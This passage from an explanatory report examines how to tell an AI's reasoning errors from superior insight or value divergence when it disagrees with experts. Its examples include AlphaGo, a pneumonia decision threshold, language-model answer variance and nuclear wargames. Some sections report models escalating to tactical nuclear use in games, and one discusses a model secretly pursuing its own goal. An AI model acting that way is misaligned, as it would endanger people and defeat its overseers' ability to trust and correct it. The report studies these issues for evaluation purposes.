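# Telling reasoning error from value divergence when AI judgments depart from human experts

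## Three explanations when an AI and the experts disagree

People now ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems questions they used to ask only specialists, such as whether to treat a patient, how strong a legal claim is, or which strategy to follow. Sometimes the system's answer contradicts the expert consensus, meaning the answer that a large majority of qualified people give when they judge the same question independently. There are three possible explanations. The system may have made a reasoning error, meaning it has a fact, a probability or an inference wrong. It may have superior insight, meaning its beliefs are more accurate than the experts'. Or there may be value divergence, meaning the system weights the possible outcomes differently and would decide differently even from the same facts.

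Anyone acting on the AI's answer needs to know which explanation applies, because each calls for a different response. If the AI made an error, it should be corrected. If it had an insight, the experts should learn from it. If the values diverge, someone has to decide whose weighting of values should govern the decision. The three are hard to tell apart because each reaches the user as a conclusion that looks wrong to people who know the field.

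### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

A Go match played in Seoul in March 2016 includes an example of each explanation. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and score points for the territory they surround. AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won four.

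*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo learned. A neural network was first trained to predict strong human players' moves from 30 million positions. On new positions, it picked the human's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then improved the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero at every point before the end. Another network, the value network, learned to estimate from a position alone who would win. In a real game, AlphaGo simulated many continuations, scored them with the value network and with quick playouts to the end, and chose the move that the simulations had visited most often. AlphaGo therefore had an estimate of its chance of winning at every turn, and DeepMind later published some of these estimates.

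In game 2, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, a move so unconventional that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. The American Go E-Journal reported that from the middle of the game AlphaGo estimated it would probably win, while the commentators could not tell who was ahead.

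Winning the game does not prove that this one move was good, since a strong player can win despite a bad move. Better evidence came from KataGo, a newer and separate Go program. In the analysis accompanying AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo makes one other exchange of stones first and then plays the same move. Professionals also began to copy AlphaGo. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, describe an early invasion of the corner. Players had long disparaged the textbook version because it gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out some of the customary follow-up moves, which reduced that influence, and at least one professional soon tried the idea in an official game.

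Two games after move 37, it was AlphaGo that made the mistake. Lee, who had lost three in a row, played a brilliant move 78, and AlphaGo answered it wrongly, according to the commentators in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). The value network's estimate was still around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87, according to a post by Hassabis reproduced in WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016). AlphaGo therefore played for eight moves on a false estimate of its position. KataGo's analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) still has AlphaGo comfortably ahead after Lee's move, which suggests that AlphaGo's reply lost the advantage.

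AlphaGo then made a run of moves so bad that Irpan (2016), who had played about ten games of Go in his life, could see that one of them was awful. He theorizes that the search treats the opponent as a copy of AlphaGo. Once it finds that careful play loses against such an opponent, it chooses moves that win only if the other side blunders. He had seen the same behavior when he tested this kind of search on tic-tac-toe. When the opponent had two ways to win on the next turn, the program blocked neither and started a line of its own. If he is right, AlphaGo's later moves were also errors, this time about how Lee would reply.

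Google reported after the match that, according to DeepMind's data, AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee's move 78 each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Both were strong moves, so rarity among experts is poor evidence of error. It is also no evidence of insight, since AlphaGo's worst moves in game 4 were presumably just as rare.

Commentators also complained of moves that gave away points. Late in game 2, AlphaGo made one that many of them called a mistake. Irpan saw two explanations. The search may have failed to detect that the move lowered AlphaGo's chance of winning, or it may have found that the move raised that chance, for example by closing off a part of the board where something could still go wrong. He favoured the second because AlphaGo won and because programs of this type are strongest in the endgame.

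Such a trade doesn't lower AlphaGo's reward, because a win by half a point and a win by fifty both count as +1. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* gives the example that AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by 50. The article adds that few people would give up a slightly riskier chance to crush an opponent. Tom's Hardware's *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player* reported that in 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. A commentator who values the margin for its own sake could agree with AlphaGo about every likely continuation and still rate its move lower.

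Even this example is only partly a difference in objective. Irpan notes that human players' forecasts are fuzzy, so they seek points partly because a big lead leaves room for mistakes. To that extent, the commentators wanted a win, which is what AlphaGo was built to pursue, but their assessment of how safe a narrow lead was differed from AlphaGo's. Only their remaining preference for a large victory is a difference in objective.

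The experts could not classify AlphaGo's early play in game 5. Michael Redmond, an American professional commentating on the match, thought that move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4. Ten moves later AlphaGo let a group of its stones die. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, then studied the program's data and found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed at that moment (Fan, 2016, *Game 5*). The dead stones made a profitable sequence possible at the bottom of the board, and by move 68 the estimate was above 70%. Fan still thought that AlphaGo might have missed a chance to finish the game early. Irpan, writing straight after the game, called the early fighting an error and said that the program had failed to recognise a known tactic.

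The steady estimate doesn't settle this, because AlphaGo's estimate at move 79 of game 4 was also high, and it was wrong. Fan's figures show only that losing the stones did not disrupt AlphaGo's calculation, not whether the calculation was right.

After game 4, a journalist asked Hassabis about the same situation in medicine, where a system recommends what looks like a mistake and experts don't object because they suspect there is a bigger picture they cannot see. According to Irpan's record of the press conference, Hassabis answered that AlphaGo was a prototype playing a game and that healthcare would require stringent testing. That is a fair answer about mistakes, since a test that counts correct predictions can find a program that misjudges positions. But the same test would pass a program that judges positions perfectly and pursues something its users do not want.

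### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson used chess to illustrate this problem in 1944. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, an onlooker wonders why an expert has opened weakly against a novice. The expert may believe that the move is strong, or may want, out of charity, not to play a strong one. A change in either the expert's beliefs or the desire to win can change the opening, even if the other stays constant.

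In *Facts and Values*, Stevenson (1963) calls these disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when they hold incompatible views about what is true or what will happen, as when doctors differ over the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less, so they cannot both be satisfied. His example is two people who plan to dine together but want different restaurants.

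His full definitions add that neither side is content to leave the other's view alone, which fits two people arguing better than it fits a doctor and a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that later philosophers have mostly used a weaker notion, on which two parties can disagree without knowing of each other's existence. On that notion, an AI can disagree with experts without wanting to persuade them. The words "belief" and "attitude" don't have to imply a mind either. When Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, he explained that he meant the output of the value network. Similarly, an AI's belief can be the probability it assigns to something, and its attitude can be the weight it gives to an outcome.

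Most real disputes involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. When a union says wages ought to rise and the company says they ought not to, the two sides may disagree about how much the cost of living has gone up or what the company can afford. Evidence can settle those points, but the two sides also want different things. Settling the facts sometimes ends the whole dispute, because attitudes often depend on beliefs. A child who learns that a live coal burns, for example, no longer wants to touch it. But Stevenson thought two people could share all their beliefs, make no logical error, leave out no relevant evidence and still want different things because of temperament, early training or social position. He thought it was a useful rule of thumb to assume that agreement on the facts will always bring agreement in attitude, since people who assume this will look for the facts they differ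 on, but he thought nothing known at the time made the assumption probable.

He also warned against confusing a disagreement about attitudes with a disagreement in attitude. Two people who argue about whether most voters favour a tax disagree in belief about the voters' attitudes, and a survey could settle the matter. The distinction matters in medicine. If an AI and a doctor both mean to follow the patient's wishes but differ over what those wishes are, they too disagree in belief.

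### The arithmetic of a decision

A yes-or-no decision under uncertainty depends on a probability and on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be, and Stevenson's distinction fits that structure closely. For example, a patient with a cough and a fever may have pneumonia, a lung infection, and a panel of doctors and an AI each decide whether to start treatment now. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

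Write *p* for the probability that the patient has pneumonia. Treating a patient who does not have it is needless action, and leaving a patient who does have it untreated is a miss. Count each cost as the extra harm compared with having decided correctly. Treatment goes wrong only if the patient is free of pneumonia, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of needless action. Waiting goes wrong only if the patient has pneumonia, so its expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss. Treatment is the cheaper choice whenever *p* lies above the point at which these two amounts are equal. That point is the decision threshold, *t*:

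$$t = \frac{\text{cost of needless action}}{\text{cost of needless action} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

The doctors consider missing a case of pneumonia nine times as bad as treating a patient needlessly, so their threshold for treatment is a probability of 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. They estimate this patient's probability of pneumonia at 0.20, which is above the threshold, so they treat. If one needless treatment counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from treating and 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from waiting.

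The AI recommends no treatment. It may share the doctors' threshold but put the probability at only 0.05. Or it may agree that the probability is 0.20 but judge a miss to be only three times as bad as needless treatment, which raises the threshold to 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. It may also differ a little on both. An AI that put the probability at 0.15 and judged a miss to be five times as bad as needless treatment would not recommend treatment, but it would have if it had shared either the doctors' probability or their threshold.

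| | Probability of pneumonia | Miss compared with needless treatment | Threshold | Expected cost of treating | Expected cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.20 | 9 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.80 | Treat |
| AI that differs in belief | 0.05 | 9 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Do not treat |
| AI that differs in attitude | 0.20 | 3 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Do not treat |
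| AI that differs in both | 0.15 | 5 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Do not treat |

The doctors see only the last column, and a recommendation on its own does not separate beliefs from values.

Suppose a hundred patients just like this one come in, and 20 of them turn out to have pneumonia. This is an outcome check, which is later evidence, independent of both sides, that shows which belief was right. It counts heavily against an AI that put the probability at 0.05, since that AI expected about five cases. An AI that put the probability at 0.20 made the same correct forecast as the doctors, so the result doesn't count against it.

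They will still disagree about what to do with the next hundred patients. The doctors' policy treats 80 people needlessly, for a total harm of 80. The AI's policy leaves 20 people with pneumonia untreated. By the doctors' weights, that harm is 20 × 9 = 180, so their own policy is much better. By the AI's weights, it is 20 × 3 = 60, so the AI's policy is better. Both sides can study the same complete record and still prefer their own policies, which illustrates Stevenson's point that disagreement can last even when beliefs are shared.

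Two questions follow, and their order matters. Is the difference one in belief or one in attitude? And if it is in belief, who is right? An AI that differs in belief and is wrong has made a reasoning error; one that differs in belief and is right has shown superior insight. An AI that differs only in attitude is a case of value divergence, and no number of chest X-rays will show that its weights are mistaken. (Moral realists, who think that there are objective moral truths, would leave room for a fourth case, moral insight, because they treat moral disagreements as conflicts of belief, as Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, explains.)

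Someone who skips the first question may spend years collecting outcome data on a dispute that no outcome could settle, or may treat a factual mistake as a clash of values and conclude that reasonable parties may differ. The second error is especially worth checking for when the topic sounds ethical. According to Tersman, philosophers who disagree about the nature of morality can still agree that moral disputes often stem from beliefs about non-moral matters, such as the consequences of an action.

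### The objection that facts and values are entangled

All of this assumes that beliefs can be separated from attitudes. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam denied that anyone can draw a sharp line between matters of fact and value judgements, for two reasons that bear on the pneumonia case. First, people need values to establish facts. As Faerna (2008) reconstructs the argument in *Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"*, even asking "Is this a fact of the world?" presupposes standards of good evidence, which are themselves values that nobody can justify from outside. Second, some words describe and evaluate at once, and Putnam's example is "cruel". Defining it as "causing deep suffering" does not isolate the factual part, according to First Things' *Fact/Value Dichotomy*, because early surgeons and dentists caused suffering without being cruel, and "deep" is already an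 evaluation.

The same objection applies to the threshold formula. The "cost of a miss" depends on medical facts as well as values: how often untreated pneumonia gets worse, how soon the patient would come back, and how well late treatment works. An AI with a ratio of 3 to 1 might consider a death exactly as bad as the doctors do but believe that most patients with missed pneumonia return the next day and recover. Its threshold would then differ from theirs because of that belief. The probability also depends partly on values. Deciding how severe an infection must be to count as pneumonia is partly deciding which illnesses are worth treating, and two readers of the same X-ray may report different probabilities because they demand different amounts of evidence.

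Putnam's argument shows that nobody can classify every sentence in a dispute as either fact or value. That does not make sorting useless, and Putnam did not think it did. According to Times Higher Education's *A split path to a single unified truth*, he set out to undermine the dichotomy but keep the distinction. Dall'Agnol grants many of Putnam's criticisms and still finds reasons to distinguish facts from values.

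Faerna accepts the entanglement thesis but still defends what Stevenson was trying to do. Stevenson knew that beliefs and attitudes do not exist in isolation. He separated them to find out what a dispute was about and how best to reduce it. Faerna also doubts that Putnam's approach does better in the hard case, where the two sides lack a shared framework. Putnam recommends further discussion and cooperative inquiry, and Faerna asks whether this does more than state the values a democratic community already shares.

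Entanglement makes the pneumonia case more work to judge. If the AI's ratio of 3 to 1 rests on an estimate of how many untreated patients recover, that estimate is a belief, and the doctors can check it against hospital records. They can then ask for the ratio again with the recovery rate fixed. Any gap that remains is better evidence of a difference in attitude than the original ratio was. It may still depend on a factual difference that nobody has identified, so "value divergence" should be a provisional diagnosis, made only after a search for factual differences has found none.

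## Checking that the disagreement is stable and about the same question

Looking for the cause of a disagreement makes sense only if the disagreement is stable. Most of the AI systems that people now consult are language models, which write an answer one piece at a time and usually pick each piece partly at random. Because of these random picks alone, the same model can recommend treatment once and advise against it the next time. A small change in the question's wording can also reverse the answer. Even a steady answer may address a different question from the one the experts considered.

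Evaluators can catch most of these false alarms with a few easy checks. They can ask the AI the same question many times, reword it, and change the required answer format. They can then confirm that both sides had the same facts and the same stated objective, and that the experts agree among themselves.

### Repeating the question

Suppose the doctors put the pneumonia case to the AI 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and it advises against treatment 27 times. A second AI, tested the same way, advises against treatment 18 times. Anyone who asked either system once would probably see "do not treat", but the first AI's advice is stable, while the second's is not far from an even split.

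Statisticians capture the difference by splitting error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the system's average answer, so a system that makes the same mistake every time has a large bias. Variance is the spread of the individual answers around their own average. If error means the average squared distance from the correct answer, the two parts add up exactly:

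$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

We score "treat" as 1 and "do not treat" as 0, and use the doctors' answer, 1, as the reference. The first AI's average answer is 0.1, so its squared bias is 0.9² = 0.81 and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. These add up to 0.90, the share of runs in which it disagreed with the doctors. The second AI's average answer is 0.4, so its squared bias is 0.36 and its variance is 0.24, for a total of 0.60. Variance makes up 10% of the first AI's total and 40% of the second's.

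This comparison treats the doctors' answer as correct, though in a live dispute nobody yet knows whether it is. "Bias" here therefore means only a consistent departure from the experts, which could be an error, an insight or a difference in values. Measuring variance doesn't require a reference answer, so the doctors can do it before anyone knows who is right.

### The Hot Mess study

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to study how language models fail. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They generally drew at least 30 answers per question.

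Their main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. At 0 the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1 all of its error comes from variation between runs. For multiple-choice questions they replaced squared distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Bias is then the divergence between the correct answer and the model's average distribution over the options, and variance is the average divergence between that average distribution and each run. Two other formulas gave qualitatively similar results.

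The clearest finding is that, on every task, errors were more scattered on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Hard questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning were much more scattered, though about as accurate.

Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate throughout. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the latter trend noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a curve. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance.

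The researchers drew 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in proportion to group size and bias did not change. Averaging repeated answers therefore helps someone diagnose a disagreement by reducing the scatter and leaving the bias, which still needs an explanation.

The measure drew criticism within days. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a blogger called RobertM pointed out that a ratio doesn't measure how large the errors are. A model with tiny errors scores as highly incoherent if most of them are scatter, and a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. RobertM also read the results on model size as mixed at best. In reply, one of the paper's authors conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. Another, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein,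 defended the measure and said that the errors of a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, because the model would keep steering towards the same unwanted outcome.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* challenges the finding on reasoning length. A long chain of reasoning can make more answer options look defensible than a short one can. If so, the extra scatter in the answers comes from the questions and is weak evidence about the models.

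These objections matter a great deal for forecasts about future AI, which were the paper's goal. They matter less for a doctor with one case and one model, who can read the 30 answers directly and doesn't need the ratio. The link with reasoning length, whatever its cause, is a reason to distrust single answers most on questions that need long reasoning, and disputes with experts are often about such questions.

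### What scatter and stability can reveal

A decision-maker should give an outcome the same weight from one run to the next. If an AI counts a miss as three times as bad as needless treatment and puts the probability of pneumonia at 0.20, it should advise against treatment every time. An AI that recommends treatment in 12 runs out of 30 is not applying one fixed ratio to one fixed probability. Inconsistency across runs therefore counts against value divergence as the explanation. Hägele and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, when asked about being disconnected, responded differently in nearly every run. Someone who had seen only one of those responses might have taken it as evidence of what the model values.

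There is an exception when a case lies close to the decision threshold. In the earlier example, the AI that differed from the doctors in both belief and attitude put the probability at 0.15 and had a threshold of 0.17. If its estimate varied between 0.12 and 0.20 from run to run, its recommendation would flip even though its ratio stayed at 5 to 1. An inconsistent recommendation can therefore hide a stable difference in values, so it helps to record the AI's probability in each run as well as its decision.

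A stable answer proves even less, because an AI that has learned an outdated recovery rate will repeat the same mistake in all 30 runs, and an AI that has correctly noticed something the doctors missed will be just as consistent. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares a model's bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale. Weighing the steak a hundred times gives a precise weight that is still too high, and only a comparison with something outside the scale will reveal the error.

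Hägele and colleagues associate bias with "systematic misalignment", the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. RobertM objected that bias can also come from a lack of ability. The small models trained to imitate a search missed their target because they were not good enough at the task, not because they had a different objective. Of the criticisms, this one matters most for separating errors from values, because both value divergence and incompetence can produce bias.

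### Rewording the question

An answer can be steady under one wording and change under another. The doctors could ask "Should we treat this patient?" and then "Should we hold off treating this patient?" If the AI says no to both, it is leaning towards the word "no", and the doctors have learned very little about how it judges pneumonia. They could also swap the order of the options, or ask for a written recommendation instead of a choice between two letters. Each version needs its own repeats, since the answers to two wordings tried once each can differ by chance.

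On questions with known answers, wording seems to have little effect on the overall score. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) cites Messing's analysis of MMLU results, in which differences in question difficulty accounted for 72.2% of the variance in estimated accuracy and three features of the prompt together accounted for 2.7%. But an average can stay the same while individual answers change in opposite directions, and a dispute with experts is often about a single case.

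In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) ran this check on decisions that involve values. They gave models and clinicians descriptions of people with conditions such as autism. In some versions they moved the negative information to the beginning, and in others they replaced a photograph of a calm or cheerful face with one showing negative emotion. Neither change significantly affected the models or the clinicians, though the researchers acknowledge that the changes may have been too subtle.

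Translation is a stronger form of rewording. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models advise the only nuclear-armed side in a fictional conflict. The researchers fix the first nine rounds in advance, and the model decides only the tenth, on a scale whose top level is a nuclear launch. They vary only the language, so any difference larger than the usual variation between runs must come from the language. There is some reason to expect a difference, since Hannah Waight and colleagues, whose work League and Dawson cite, found that models give more regime-friendly answers when questioned in the language of a country that tightly controls its press.

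Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, turn this kind of comparison into a rule. If a gap between humans and an AI persists across prompts, roles and objectives, they look for its source in what the system has learned and how it represents the world. If the gap changes when those things change, they look to the instructions and the setting. They propose this rule but report no experiment that tests it. It also does not separate beliefs from values, because a false belief and an unusual weighting could both persist across every prompt. It can identify disagreements that come from the set-up, which people can easily mistake for a trait of the AI, as research on nuclear wargames shows.

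### The same facts and the same objective: nuclear wargames

In a wargame, players act as decision-makers in an invented conflict. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Experts and models played separately through a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. Both received the same briefing, options and priorities from the president, in order of importance: protect the lives of US service members, minimise damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis.

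Counting the actions on which an AI matches the experts is a poor way to summarize whether they agree, because it gives a minor precaution the same weight as opening fire. The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them at rates not significantly different from the experts', compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was the most like the experts by that count, but in a direct comparison of the three models, it was the most likely to fire at Chinese vessels and to let a new AI-guided weapon operate fully automatically.

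The models' aggressiveness and the number of actions they chose also depended on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players first or state the team's decision directly. The stated objective affected their choices too. Surprisingly, when the briefing included the president's priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose less often to hold fire unless fired upon. Protecting service members came first among those priorities and avoiding escalation came last.

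In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing national leaders in 21 nuclear crisis games. Each turn, they chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

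No human experts played Payne's game, so its results don't show that these models care less about nuclear war than people do. The comparison is with real leaders, who have not used a nuclear weapon since 1945 but were not playing by Payne's rules. Those rules gave territory to whichever side chose the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead in territory won the game outright. Some scenarios also pushed one side to attack. In one game, Claude justified pressing its advantage by citing the scenario's line that "this opportunity may not come again". Human experts might also have escalated under these rules, but finding out would require having some of them play.

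GPT-5.2's results show how much the set-up can matter. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, a tester who had run only one kind of game would have called GPT-5.2 restrained or hawkish depending on whether the games had a deadline.

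League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result from their own game. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute, and the AI players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson then gave Red some tactical nuclear weapons, the players still avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

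They ran each version only a few times, and they are frank that this cannot establish a cause. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since Payne's players chose from a menu and faced goals that the game had set. They see three candidate explanations for the escalation:

- **The model.** Payne puts the source in the models themselves, and has some evidence for this. In the same alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini climbed quickly to threats of strategic nuclear attack, whereas two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.
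- **The training text.** Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that models learn from writing about nuclear strategy, which has far more to offer on threats and resolve than on backing down. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts seldom reach the training text.
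- **The game.** League and Dawson suspect the objectives that the designers set.

Each explanation leads to a different diagnosis. If training has made a model unusually tolerant of nuclear use, the disagreement is value divergence. If the model has learned from public statements to overestimate other states' readiness to strike, it has a false belief. If the designers told it to win and rewarded escalation, it may share the experts' beliefs and values but have answered a different question.

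League and Dawson propose an experiment to test their suspicion. It would run a few hundred games with one fixed version of one model and one scenario, varying both whether players choose moves from a menu or write their own and whether they set their own goals or receive them. If nuclear use appeared mainly when the game supplied the goals, the earlier studies would have been measuring the effect of the game's design. If it appeared in all four combinations, the more likely cause would be the model or its training text. The experiment could not separate those two, because every run uses the same model with the same training.

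The pneumonia case needs the same check. If the hospital's instructions to the AI include a line about cutting unnecessary antibiotics that the doctors have never seen, the AI's higher threshold may come from that line. The remedy is to give both sides the same written case and objective, then ask both again.

### Reciting an answer

A model can receive the right facts and still not use them. League and Dawson ran Napoleonic wargames in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They connect this with a finding by researchers at MIT and Boston University that language models do worse on tasks with counterfactual conditions, as though they were reciting rather than reasoning.

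A player who invades every time, no matter how the war is going, has not weighed the state of the war. The invasion is therefore not evidence of insight or of a taste for conquest, although repetition alone would make it look like a firm strategic judgement. League and Dawson suggest starting from the exact historical record and changing it gradually to find the point at which the model stops following history. The same idea works in medicine, by changing a detail that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. If an AI advises against treatment for a healthy 30-year-old and gives the same advice, in much the same words, for a frail 85-year-old, it is probably reciting a memorized answer.

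### Whether the experts agree among themselves

Experts often disagree with one another, though this report has so far treated them as a single party. The study by Wodziński and colleagues concerned the boards that assess disability in Poland. Eighteen physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models read fictional cases, rated how well each person functioned, and decided whether that person needed constant or long-term care or assistance. In real cases, a decision that the person does need it can bring the family substantial support.

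On average, the physicians said yes to 3.67 out of ten cases and the psychologists to 5.35. The models averaged 3.57, not significantly different from the physicians but well below the psychologists. An evaluator who had recruited only physicians would have found no disagreement to explain, while one who had recruited only psychologists would have concluded that the models were too strict.

The match between the models and the physicians is uncertain for two reasons. Each model judged both versions of every case, 20 in all, so the averages are comparable only if the models' figure is also per ten cases. If it is out of 20, the models were about half as generous as the physicians. The 21 model results also come from seven models run three times each, so they are not 21 independent opinions. Neither problem affects the gap between the two professions, though that gap is estimated from a small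 sample of 35 people.

The physicians and psychologists had rated the people's functioning much the same. A phrase in the regulations, "basic life needs", seems to have divided them. In interviews, most physicians took it to mean bodily functioning and self-care, such as getting out of bed, eating and dressing. Most psychologists also included emotional, social and communication needs. Most of the models defined it as the physicians did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned communication but did not answer yes any more often as a result. Wodziński and colleagues suspect that the models learned the medical view from their training text or from later training, and suggest comparing models before and after that later training to find out which.

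For the pneumonia case, this means asking each doctor separately, before they confer, and noting each one's specialty. If nine out of ten would treat, there is an expert consensus for the AI to depart from. If the lung specialists would treat and the general practitioners would wait, the AI has taken a side in an existing argument, and the doctors' own reasons are the best place to start looking for its cause. (Whether a consensus is likely to be right is a separate matter.)

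### One word, two concepts

In the dispute over "basic life needs", the two parties represent the same thing differently. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) calls this misalignment, though in AI research the word more often means that a system has the wrong goals. The paper contrasts misalignment with divergence, where two parties give different judgements, for instance different probabilities that a statement is true. Psychologists usually measure only divergence.

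Two people can hold different beliefs about a subject and still give the same answers on a test. Galileo put the sun at the centre of the universe and Pope Urban VIII put the earth there, yet early versions of the two theories made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky. A test based on those predictions would have found that the two men agreed. People can also share the belief that a test covers and disagree because of one it omits. For example, two people may both believe that vaccines come from scientific research but differ over making them compulsory because only one of them trusts academic research. Someone who had asked them only where vaccines come from could easily attribute the disagreement to values, when it came from different beliefs about how reliable researchers are.

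Giving both sides the same data can fail to resolve a disagreement, as Oktar and colleagues explain. The stars look the same size all year round. Believers in a central earth took this as confirmation, since the earth would then always be equally far from the stars. Believers in a central sun said the stars were too distant for the earth's movement to make a visible difference. More such observations would have left both sides more confident. Shared data can even widen a disagreement. If one person thinks a source tends to tell the truth and another thinks it tends to mislead, every new statement from that source moves their beliefs in opposite directions. Observing the cycle of Venus helped in astronomy because the two theories made different predictions about it.

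In the pneumonia case, the doctors and the AI may mean different things by "pneumonia". The doctors may mean any lung infection they would diagnose at the bedside, and the AI may mean an infection that shows up on an X-ray. The doctors' 0.20 and the AI's 0.05 could then both be accurate, because they would be probabilities of different things. Asking each side for a definition is a start, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's broader definition made no difference to its decisions, so a definition may not reveal the concept each side actually applies. A better test is to avoid the word and ask both sides for the probability of something unambiguous, such as a visible patch of infection on an X-ray taken today. If the answers are still 0.20 and 0.05, the two sides do disagree about the patient.

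## Estimating in advance who is likely to be right

Once the doctors know that the disagreement is real, and before they examine the case itself, they should write down starting odds for each explanation of the disagreement, based only on how similar disputes have turned out. A strange recommendation deserves careful study if the AI has been right in half of its past disputes with specialists, but is probably a mistake if the AI has been right in only one out of twenty, however convincing its reasoning sounds.

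A doctor should estimate the starting odds before reading the details of a case, because those details can distort the estimate. A doctor who has already read and liked the AI's explanation will tend to remember the disputes that the AI won. That doctor would also count the explanation twice, once in the starting odds and again as evidence.

It is difficult to choose which past disputes to count, a group forecasters call a reference class. The ideal one here would be the hospital's record of earlier disagreements between this AI and these doctors about chest infections, with a later test result for each. Suppose the record holds 40 disputes and the AI was right in 10 of them. The AI's rate is 25%, but with so few cases the long-run rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 14% to 40%. Adding disputes from other hospitals, about other illnesses and with other AI systems, would narrow the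 range, but the resulting rate might not apply to this AI or these patients. Whichever group the doctors choose, they have to include disputes regardless of who turned out to be right, so a file of the AI's most impressive catches would be useless.

A reviewer who has no such record can start from how often expert consensus has failed in the past.

### Medical practices that later trials reversed

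In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) found it no better than a lesser treatment, which the researchers call a reversal. Another 138 (38%) reaffirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to two more journals and later years. It found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomized trials and reported the rate as 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, so they had no established practice to reverse. Among the other 1,644 trials, the rate was 24%. Leaving out trials of new practices also triples the rate in *The frequency of medical reversals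 in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covers cancer journals.

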